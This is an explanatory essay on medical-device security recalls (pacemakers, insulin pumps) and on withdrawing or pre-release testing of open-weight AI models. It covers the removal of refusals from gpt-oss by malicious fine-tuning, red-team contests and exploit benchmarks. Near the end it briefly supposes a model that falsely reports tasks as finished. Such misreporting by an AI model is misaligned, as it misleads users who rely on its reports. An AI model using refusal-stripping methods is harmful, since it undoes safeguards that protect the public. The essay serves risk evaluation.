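Replacing a flawed pacemaker takes surgery, and even updating its software interferes for a few minutes with the device that keeps a patient's heart beating. In 2017 the medical company Abbott offered a security update for 465,000 pacemakers in the US. Two years later, only about a quarter of its active heart implants had received a security update. In 2019 Medtronic recalled insulin pumps that it could not update, and more than three years later it was still trying to reach their users.

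### Why implants accepted commands from anyone

A pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse to the heart when it beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can do the same and also deliver a strong shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm. Doctors read and adjust both by radio, using a device called a programmer.

In 2008 Daniel Halperin and other American researchers showed that a computer-controlled radio could take the programmer's place. In a laboratory, they sent commands to a commercial defibrillator, which did not check who was sending them. One command made it deliver a shock. The attack worked only from a few centimetres away. *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh et al., 2011) reported changing the settings of newer implants from as far as 14 metres. These models had a longer-range radio so that doctors could monitor patients at home and surgeons could keep the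 programmer further from an operation.

*Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) explains why a simple password would not solve the problem. An unconscious patient might arrive alone at an emergency room, perhaps in a foreign country, and the staff may need to identify the implant, read its records and change its settings within minutes. If the implant accepted commands only from the patient's own clinic, the emergency staff would be shut out. Giving every hospital the key would avoid this, but a key that thousands of people hold is likely to leak, and every implant would then need a new one.

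The battery is another constraint. It typically lasted five to seven years, and because it is sealed inside the implant, replacing it requires another operation. Every radio message uses some of its charge, even a reply refusing an unauthorized request, so an attacker might drain the battery by sending repeated requests. A false shock uses far more energy. A defibrillator's shock takes between 14 and 40 joules, at least 560,000 times the energy of a pacing pulse, which uses about 25 microjoules. One shock can shorten the battery's life by weeks.

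Implants can also stay in use for up to about ten years, according to Gollakota and colleagues, who noted that many existing models might not have enough memory for encryption. A manufacturer that began adding proper security in 2011 could therefore still have had patients with unprotected implants until about 2021.

Halperin and colleagues suggested that an implant might relax its access rules when it detected a medical emergency, since treatment from an unverified person would usually be better than none. An attacker would then have a reason to fake an emergency. They also wanted authorised people to be able to update an implant's software, because removing a pacemaker or defibrillator can lead to serious infection and death. Faulty firmware was already a common reason for recalls, accounting for 216,533 (41%) of the 523,145 recalled pacemakers and defibrillators in the figures they cited.

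### A warning from a short seller

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart implants. Muddy Waters had shorted St. Jude's stock, so it stood to profit if the share price fell. The security company MedSec had done the research and taken its findings to Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer.

According to Fornell (2016), the report described one attack that made an implant malfunction, apparently pacing the heart at a dangerous rate, and another that drained its battery. Both supposedly worked from about 50 feet away. Muddy Waters also speculated that someone could attack patients on a large scale through Merlin@home, a bedside monitor that collects data from an implant and sends it to the clinic. Baranchuk and colleagues note that the report's evidence consisted of screenshots.

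St. Jude denied the claims and sued Muddy Waters, according to Fornell (2017). But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, issued a warning, and the company released a fix for the bedside monitors. To Fornell, the warning seemed to contradict St. Jude's denials. In August the FDA confirmed that somebody with commercially available equipment could access the pacemakers and cause rapid battery loss or inappropriate pacing, much as Muddy Waters had alleged. A separate government team judged that the attack would require "high skill", according to Mezher (2017), in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*.

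Patients had little way to judge the dispute in the meantime. Muddy Waters would profit if the flaws looked serious, and St. Jude, which was selling itself to Abbott for $25 billion, had at least as much reason to make them look trivial. The FDA had no such stake, but it took more than four months to publish its first warning.

Publicity may have made St. Jude and Abbott act faster, but nobody knows how they would have responded to a private report. The publicity was hard on patients, who spent a year knowing about an alleged flaw in their implants that no doctor could fix. Temkin could at least argue that others already had the Tegra exploit and planned to sell it. MedSec seems to have had no comparable reason to go public, so it should probably have told the manufacturer first and kept publication as a threat.

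### Three minutes in a clinic

Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude in January 2017, and that August it released new firmware for six pacemaker families. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the FDA's announcement. After the update, any equipment that tries to communicate with the pacemaker must prove it is authorised. The update also limits which commands the pacemaker accepts by radio and stops it from sending unencrypted data, according to Mezher. IT Pro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reports another 280,000 affected pacemakers outside the US.

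The FDA called this a recall, although the pacemakers stayed in patients' bodies. Each patient had to visit a clinic, where a doctor or technician installed the firmware in about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute. Patients could not install the update at home through the bedside monitor. Allowing that would have given anyone who took over a monitor a possible route to the pacemaker's firmware.

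St. Jude had recorded how often earlier firmware updates went wrong. At the same rates, updating all 465,000 US pacemakers would have the following results.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

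Most of these failures are minor. A pacemaker that reloads its old firmware works as it did before, and a clinic can re-enter lost settings if it printed them first, as the FDA advised. But a complete loss of function could kill a patient whose heart does not beat adequately without help. The FDA therefore suggested updating these patients' pacemakers where temporary pacing equipment is ready.

Nobody had ever reported such an attack on a patient, while the update had a 0.003% chance, or about 1 in 33,000, of disabling the pacemaker. If an attack and a disabled pacemaker were equally harmful, the update would be worth installing only if it lowered the patient's chance of an attack over the remaining life of the device by more than 1 in 33,000. Nobody knows what that chance is, but for most people, who have no skilled enemy likely to come within radio range, it could easily be lower than 1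 in 33,000.

However, a pacemaker that fails during an update does so in front of medical staff at a time they chose, whereas an attack could happen while the patient is asleep or driving. A failed update also affects only one patient, but a working attack could be copied and used on many. Clinics could not respond quickly if that happened, because installing 465,000 updates at three minutes each takes more than 23,000 hours, not counting the rest of the appointment. That is a good reason to update pacemakers before any sign of an attack.

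The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors. It told them to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient preferred. This seems right, because the risks and benefits differ so much between patients. Somebody whose pacemaker is due for replacement within a year can reasonably wait, because new ones have all come with the update since 28 August 2017. But the FDA and Abbott recommended against surgically removing any pacemaker just because of the flaw.

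### Who took the update

Abbott extended the programme to 11 families of defibrillators in April 2018 (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). These patients had a more concrete reason to accept the update, because the new firmware also made the device vibrate if its battery began to drain abnormally. MassDevice's *Abbott releases cybersecurity, battery update for high voltage implantable cardiac devices* links that battery fault, which was unrelated to hacking, to two reported deaths.

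According to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019), doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators by November 2019, an estimated 25% of the company's active devices. Abbott reported complications in 0.032% of updates, or about 130 patients. Most had discomfort from the backup pacing, about 28 had minor problems such as dizziness or breathlessness, and roughly one fainted or had a similarly serious problem. About 16 needed further surgery.

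These are the manufacturer's own figures, and they exclude any complication that a clinic did not report. But they suggest that the update was about as safe as Abbott had predicted. Some of the surgery was also avoidable, because a few defibrillators had an existing fault in their radio hardware that could stop an update from finishing and leave the device stuck in backup mode. Abbott planned to have the programmer check for this fault before starting an update, which it expected to halve the rate of surgery.

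Other sources report almost the same uptake. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. In January 2022, Qian, Channels and colleagues put the figure at 24% of eligible devices in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks*. If that was a new count, uptake had more or less stopped after 2019, but they may have been repeating an older estimate.

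Only about one in four devices received the update, even though it required no surgery, had the regulator's approval and took less than three minutes. The patients were not especially hard to find, because people with heart implants go for regular check-ups. Qian and colleagues suggest that many patients put off the update because no cyberattack was known to have harmed anyone and there were reports of permanent malfunction. By contrast, the fix for the bedside monitors reached nearly all those in active use, because the company could install it remotely.

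This difference in uptake created a new danger. Qian and colleagues describe a woman who went to an emergency department after her defibrillator shocked her twice without warning. Her bedside monitor had the new software, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. The two repeatedly connected and disconnected over a short period, which the defibrillator treated as a possible cyberattack, so it switched to backup mode. In that mode it shocks any heart rhythm faster than 146 beats per minute. She had a history of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with rates above 150. Her doctors concluded that atrial fibrillation had most likely triggered the shocks, although backup mode had kept no recording to confirm it.

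The doctors restored her settings and installed the update. They thought hers was the first reported case and that others were likely, because almost three-quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatched combination. Even patients who declined the firmware had a different system than before, because the company had already changed the monitor beside the bed. A maker that can update only part of a system needs to test the new part with the old parts that will remain in use, possibly for years.

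The documented injuries from this episode therefore came from the protections, not attackers. Abbott may still have been right to release the protections, because nobody can count the attacks they may have prevented. But a security fix can be at least as risky as the flaw it addresses, particularly when the flaw is hard to exploit.

### Insulin pumps that could not be updated

An insulin pump is worn outside the body and delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps exchanged radio messages with blood glucose meters and other accessories. Someone nearby with the right equipment could also send messages to the pumps. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (27 June 2019) warned that this person could make a pump deliver too much insulin, causing dangerously low blood sugar, or stop delivering it, which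 can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

Medtronic could not update these pumps, so the FDA advised patients to switch to a different model. Medtronic offered alternative pumps to an estimated 4,000 US patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). Some later units did not have the flaw. For the Paradigm 523 and 723, for example, the recall covered only software version 2.4A and earlier. Like the owner of an early Switch, a patient with an older unit could get the corrected version only by replacing the device.

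Patients waiting for a replacement had to protect themselves. The FDA told them to keep the pump with them, keep its serial number private, watch their blood sugar closely and immediately cancel any dose they had not requested. These compensating controls are weak because a person who is asleep can't cancel a dose. They also add to the already considerable work of managing diabetes.

Medtronic had so far identified 4,000 potential users and was working with distributors to find more, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA issues new alert on Medtronic insulin pump security*. A manufacturer may know which distributor bought a pump without knowing who uses it now. Patients move, change doctors, and sometimes keep an old pump as a spare or pass it on.

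In January 2023, three and a half years after the first warning, Medtronic wrote to users again (Medtronic, *Urgent*, 2023). The company said the risk had not changed, but it wanted to be sure all active users knew about it. It asked everyone, even people who had answered in 2019, to return a signed form. It also announced that it would discontinue the pumps that April.

In its 2019 warning, the FDA said patients should replace their pumps, but in its 2023 warning, Medtronic told customers they could keep them if they took precautions. Medtronic called this action a "correction", though for anyone who kept the pump it consisted only of instructions. Some users had good reason to keep their pumps, including people who relied on the open radio link to run homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically.

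The FDA placed the recall in Class II, its middle category, for products that may cause temporary harm or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) is the record for one model, of which only 38 units were on the US market. In June 2026, seven years after the recall began, it was still open, meaning that not all of those pumps had been accounted for as corrected or removed. Paperwork may explain some of the delay.

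A developer that wants to warn everyone using an old open-weight model will have even more difficulty than a company that can rely on prescriptions, distributors and a regulator. The developer may know how many times the model was downloaded, but usually not by whom, and it knows nothing about copies that users have passed to one another.

In September 2022 the FDA also issued an alert about newer pumps, Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 630G and 670G. Someone nearby could gain access to one of these pumps, but only while the user was pairing it with another component. This gave an attacker much less opportunity than the older pumps did, so switching was probably still worthwhile for a patient worried about an attack.

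### A shield outside the body

Gollakota and colleagues looked for a way to protect people who already had a vulnerable implant without changing the implant. They built a radio device called the shield, which the patient wears close to the implant, perhaps as a necklace. An authorised programmer sends encrypted messages to the shield, which checks them and relays them to the implant. The shield jams messages from anyone else by transmitting random noise over them.

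The shield jams the implant's transmissions with noise to stop eavesdroppers, but it has to receive those transmissions itself to pass them on to the doctor. It therefore has two antennas side by side. One transmits the noise, and the other receives the implant's signal while transmitting an "antidote" that cancels the noise at that antenna.

If *j* is the noise and *x* the antidote, the unwanted signal at the receiving antenna is

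*y* = *H*<sub>1</sub>*j* + *H*<sub>2</sub>*x*.

Here *H*<sub>1</sub> describes how the noise changes on its way from the first antenna to the second, and *H*<sub>2</sub> how the antidote changes within the second antenna's own circuits. The shield measures both. It can then make *y* zero by choosing

*x* = −(*H*<sub>1</sub>/*H*<sub>2</sub>)*j*.

Anywhere else, the noise and the antidote arrive changed by different amounts, so they do not cancel. An eavesdropper can't calculate the noise and subtract it, because it is random and only the shield has a copy. Earlier radios that could transmit and receive at once needed antennas half a wavelength apart. At the frequency implants use, that is about 37 centimetres, which is too far apart for a necklace.

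The cancellation was imperfect, reducing the noise by about 32 decibels, or a factor of roughly 1,600. The researchers set the noise 100 times stronger than the implant's signal, so after cancellation the shield received that signal at about 16 times the strength of the leftover noise. It lost only 0.2% of the implant's messages. An eavesdropper 20 centimetres away got nearly half of the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing.

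The shield also listens for commands addressed to the implant and jams any that did not come through the shield. Implants discard garbled messages, so a jammed command has no effect. The team tested this on two Medtronic models, a defibrillator and a device that coordinates the heart's chambers. To imitate a human body, they placed each implant on four centimetres of minced beef and covered it with a centimetre of bacon. They sent commands from different places, 100 times from each with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

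| Attacker's equipment | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programmer, legal power | Commands worked from up to 14 m | None worked, even from 20 cm |
| Custom radio, 100 times the shield's power | Commands worked from up to 27 m | Worked only within 5 m and in direct view |

The shield could not block every command from an attacker who exceeded the legal limit on transmitting power, but it forced that attacker to come much closer and sounded an alarm whenever a command got through. It also gave some false alarms when a powerful signal came from nearby but failed to reach the implant.

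A shield worn as a necklace offers a fairly simple way to resolve the conflict between securing an implantable medical device (IMD) and keeping it accessible in an emergency. Its developers explain in Secure Medicine's *How can we protect an IMD without requiring that it be surgically replaced?* (2011) that the shield "fails open" when it is off or absent, so emergency staff can remove the necklace and reach the implant with an ordinary programmer. A mistake in the shield's software is also much easier to fix than one in the implant, because the patient can hand the shield back.

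The jammer protects patients only while they wear it and keep it charged. The researchers assumed that an attacker would not remove it, and they warned that the legality of jamming varies by place. Their prototype was a pair of laboratory radio boards, not a finished necklace. It does not appear to have become a product. One likely reason is that patients would have to accept a daily inconvenience to prevent an attack that has never been reported, when most would not accept three minutes in a clinic for an update.

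A simpler control is to turn the radio off. When Vice President Dick Cheney received a new defibrillator in 2007, doctors had the manufacturer disable its wireless connection in case somebody tried to assassinate him through it. Abbott later gave doctors a similar option for defibrillators that could not take its 2018 update, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA warnings. Turning the radio off protects the patient more reliably than a shield, but the clinic can no longer monitor the patient at home. For most people, that loss outweighs the added security, since remote monitoring can catch ordinary heart and battery problems, which are far more common than attacks.

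### Section 524B and older devices

Until 2023, US law had no specific cybersecurity requirement for new medical devices. The FDA relied on its general safety powers and on guidance that manufacturers were not strictly required to follow. Congress added such a requirement in December 2022, in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the section took effect on 29 March 2023.

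The section applies to a "cyber device", which broadly means one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer seeking permission to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and handling flaws after sale, including coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must make updates available on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for a critical flaw that could cause uncontrolled risk. It must also list the device's software components, including those from other companies or open-source projects.

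The list of components helps with flaws in shared software, a problem that many manufacturers have, though Abbott and Medtronic did not in these cases. The FDA has issued alerts about such flaws, including in Log4j, a program for recording events that was in a great many products. A hospital with a component list can check whether its devices contain the faulty code without waiting for each manufacturer to find out. This would help with a flaw like the one in EDK II, where several companies stood between the original code and its users.

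The FDA's June 2025 guidance explains what manufacturers should submit under section 524B. The agency also directs them to a June 2026 paper on penetration testing from MDIC, a partnership between regulators and the device industry. In penetration testing, specialists attack a product to find its weaknesses.

A new pump like the Paradigm would now be difficult to get approved, because its manufacturer could not credibly promise to update it. But section 524B requires manufacturers to make updates available, not to ensure that patients receive them. Abbott made its update available to everyone eligible, but about three-quarters of devices did not receive it. To get more devices updated, a manufacturer has to make the update safer or easier to install, or persuade clinics to offer it at every check-up.

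The section also does little for devices already in use. It applies when a manufacturer asks to sell something new or makes certain changes to an old product, so manufacturers don't have to rebuild a pump approved in 2005. Regulators call a device of any age "legacy" if nobody can reasonably protect it against current threats. For legacy devices, the FDA still relies mainly on 2016 guidance on handling flaws after sale, recalls, and advice to hospitals on isolating vulnerable equipment. It also promotes a report on legacy devices by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which makes recommendations but creates no new legal duties.

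Hospitals and patients still encounter flaws that software cannot fix. In December 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, needed hardware changes. Until the replacements arrived, hospitals had to rely on temporary protections.

The FDA knows of no injury or death from a cyberattack in any of the cases on its list of alerts, which goes back to 2013. It also knows of no deliberate attack on a particular device in use. This is fairly good evidence that such attacks have been rare, since somebody would probably have noticed a large one. It is weaker evidence that no individual patient has been attacked, because a hacked pump and a faulty one can produce the same symptoms. Reliable records of a device's history could help tell the two apart, and Halperin and colleagues listed such records among the things an implant should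 have.

The list of alerts does not include every security recall. In September 2026 its latest entry was a January 2025 warning about Contec patient monitors, and it omitted Baxter's recall, later in 2025, of 4,881 Life2000 ventilators over a cybersecurity flaw. Patients who need a ventilator to breathe cannot stop using it while they wait for a safer one, so a recall like this protects them only once they receive a replacement.

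## Open-weight models tested before release or withdrawn after it

Medtronic's recall of insulin pumps was slow, and withdrawing open-weight models has worked even less well. In 2024 Microsoft and Runway, which makes image and video generators, each deleted a model they had published, but other people's copies stayed online. OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead tried to work out before release how much harm their models could do.

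### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers in China published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted them a few hours later. The team apologised on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It explained that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which all new models had to complete.

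According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the board tests whether the model will carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. This was a sensible check, but Microsoft's researchers could publish a model without going through it. Chip makers are less likely to make this mistake because many people handle a design before it reaches the factory. Publishing a model takes only one upload, but a company could require a second person to approve it.

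By the time the team deleted the files, several people had downloaded them and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. The licence allowed this for two of the three models, including the largest. The release post on Hugging Face put those two under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and which the publisher cannot revoke.

Some copies were easy to find. *Not-WizardLM-2-7B* was amazingvince's repost of the smallest model, under the same licence. OctoAI, which ran models for customers, had put the largest one on its servers at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it, and kept offering it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI also ran its own toxicity tests. Novita AI, another hosting company, offered the same model under its original name.

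Microsoft's mistake in releasing WizardLM-2 before testing it probably did little harm. The model had not failed the test, and its largest version was a fine-tuned copy of Mixtral-8x22B, which anyone could already download. But Microsoft published the model without knowing whether it would pass.

In September 2025, Microsoft also removed the code for VibeVoice, an open model that generates realistic speech, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. Users had already copied it, too.

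### Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawn after years of use

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from written descriptions. Runway created it with funding from another company, Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its training data came from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion links to images with captions.

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They had found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media (2024). LAION, the group behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version eight months later.

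Cleaning the dataset protected future models, but it didn't change Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights already reflected the old data. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, therefore wanted websites to stop distributing the model. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering such versions for download, particularly if they lacked safeguards and people often used them to make abusive images.

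Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). Until then, the model, which Stanford had called the most popular for generating explicit imagery, had been easy to download. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained and did not mention the abuse images. The removal came eight months after the Stanford report and almost two years after the model's release.

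Other copies remained on Hugging Face under different account names, and Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI-generated pornography, had also been hosting the model. The removal would not have affected anyone who had already saved the model to make abusive images. It mostly inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users of one such project that the page was gone and told them to use another copy.

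Removing a model from popular websites can still reduce misuse, because some people will not search hard for another copy. The websites can remove more copies than the developer can. Hugging Face could have removed every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or WizardLM-2 from its site, whereas Runway and Microsoft could remove only the copies they had posted. Thiel was therefore right to direct his request to the platforms.

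### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since 2019, which it had planned to release the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The company published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's most unusual test, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers altered the model to make it as dangerous as they could. Developers had generally checked open-weight models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who will alter the model before using it.

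OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. First they trained it to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in computer security, using hacking puzzles from public competitions.

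OpenAI judged the results against two standards. The first was whether the altered gpt-oss reached "High" capability in biology, which under the company's safety rules means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already rated o3, one of its closed models, below that level, so the researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The second was whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, three open-weight models that people could already download.

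On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It also did worse than o3 in computer security.

The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Those results are slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own, but they don't contradict its conclusion that gpt-oss added only a little to what was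 available.

OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models the way it had gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models, which is a safer error than understating it.

OpenAI also asked outside experts, including SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, to review its method before release. According to its gpt-oss documentation, the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had labelled highly urgent.

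Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed about half of the material in several biology-related datasets, but this precaution seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They suggested that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing material.

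This was a serious attempt at the kind of insider attack that Microsoft could have tried on the Xbox One before selling it. However, the estimate reflects what attackers could do in 2025. People who downloaded gpt-oss can apply any fine-tuning method invented later, much as Ledger Donjon attacked the corrected RP2350 with a technique that nobody had used against the original. OpenAI's margin below its High threshold has to cover those improvements too. But attackers who can choose between models will usually prefer a newer, more capable one, so an old model's worst case matters less over time.

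The relative standard lets danger build up over successive releases. If each new open-weight model is allowed to be 4 points more dangerous than the best one already available, ten models in a row could each pass and together raise the danger by 40 points. Only an absolute limit would prevent this, and OpenAI used one as well. But gpt-oss came out below that limit, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release of a model that exceeded it.

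### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it was trained on more tasks, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in its general training data and to security exercises among the training tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

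Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
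| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

The limit of three attempts also matters. If every task were equally hard and a model had a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, it would solve a share

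1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>

of the tasks. Scores of 90.5% and 81% then correspond to chances of about 54% and 43% per attempt. At 43%, five attempts would be enough to solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered model solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this. Even so, an attacker running a downloaded model can try as often as they can afford to, and the cuts may have cost that person mainly some computing time.

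The exercise still had some use. Most developers do not publish a comparison between the model they released and one trained without a given precaution. Without this comparison, readers would know only that Moonshot had removed some hacking material, and they might assume that the model was now bad at hacking. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, which seems a modest and useful request.

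Moonshot said it wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That aim left room for K3.1 Pro to have some hacking ability, as long as it was no better at hacking than the best model, open or closed. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

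Outside tests support that claim but also show how capable a model can be while still fitting it. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index of hacking ability, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Moonshot's own test had ranked the DeepSeek model above K3.1 Pro. So K3.1 Pro may well have extended the frontier for open-weight models, even if it was behind the best closed ones.

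In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that K3.1 Pro was about as good at attacking three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic had more capable models than Mythos 5.

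The comparison with closed models also leaves out that, as AISI notes, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model. An open-weight model can therefore present quite different risks from a closed model with the same hacking ability. A lag of several months still has some value, because it gives people who run software time to find and fix flaws before the ability becomes available without restrictions. But a fix can take months to reach the machines that need it, as the EDK II flaw showed.

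Moonshot argued that open-weight models also help defenders, especially organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is strong because finding a flaw takes much the same skills whether one plans to fix it or exploit it. For the same reason, removing hacking material may make a model somewhat worse for defenders. Moonshot's test focused on writing a working exploit, which attackers generally need more than defenders do.

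### Twelve days before the weights

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, but at first people could use it only through the company's apps and servers. Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A developer could use an interval like this as a trial, since it can still change the model, add a filter or cancel the release of the weights.

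There is little sign that Moonshot AI did so. At launch it promised to release the weights "by Nov 4", but it gave no reason for the wait and named no result that would change the date. Artificial Analysis published its scores within about two days of the launch, so outsiders had some information before the weights were released. AISI published its results more than a month after the release.

A similar interval had been more useful for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched that model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in between and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never gained full control, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated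 attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That mattered less than the low scores, because people who downloaded the weights could have removed any safeguards.

The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI planned to examine K3 on its usual basis once the weights were public, when an alarming result could no longer stop their release. A developer could avoid this problem by first giving a few trusted testers private access to the weights. It would also have to leave the release date open until the tests were finished, because if the date is fixed regardless of the results, the results can only inform the public. OpenAI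 left its release date open in this way in July 2025.

### Reporting a flaw in a model that cannot change

OpenAI also invited the public to look for problems in gpt-oss, but only after it had published the weights. In August 2025 it announced a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding previously unknown vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. OpenAI promised to publish a report afterwards, along with a set of tests based on the confirmed findings.

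Contestants who tested gpt-oss-20b had some advantages over the people who attacked the RP2350. The model was free and could run on a good home computer, and contestants did not have to risk breaking their only copy. They could also examine its weights directly, unlike those of a closed model. But Raspberry Pi could respond to its contestants' findings by ending production of the flawed chip, while OpenAI could not stop anyone from copying the model.

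A report's value then depends mostly on who would be harmed. If a contestant finds a wording that gets the model to give dangerous instructions, the report can help OpenAI and other developers train their next models, but people who want those instructions will keep the copies of the model they already have.

Suppose instead that the model sometimes reports a task as finished when it is not. Like Cisco's customers with the Tegra flaw, the person running the model is the victim and has a strong reason to act on a warning about the fault. They can check the model's work, put protections around it, or switch to another model. A contest held after release is therefore more useful for finding faults that hurt honest users than for finding ways around safeguards.

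The same reports would have been more useful to OpenAI before it released gpt-oss-20b, when it could still have retrained the model. Giving the weights to thousands of contestants would in effect have released them, but OpenAI could have let people attack the model on its own servers for a few weeks. These testers would have missed problems that appear only when someone examines or alters the weights, so a private team would still have had to look for those.

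### A model built into a chip

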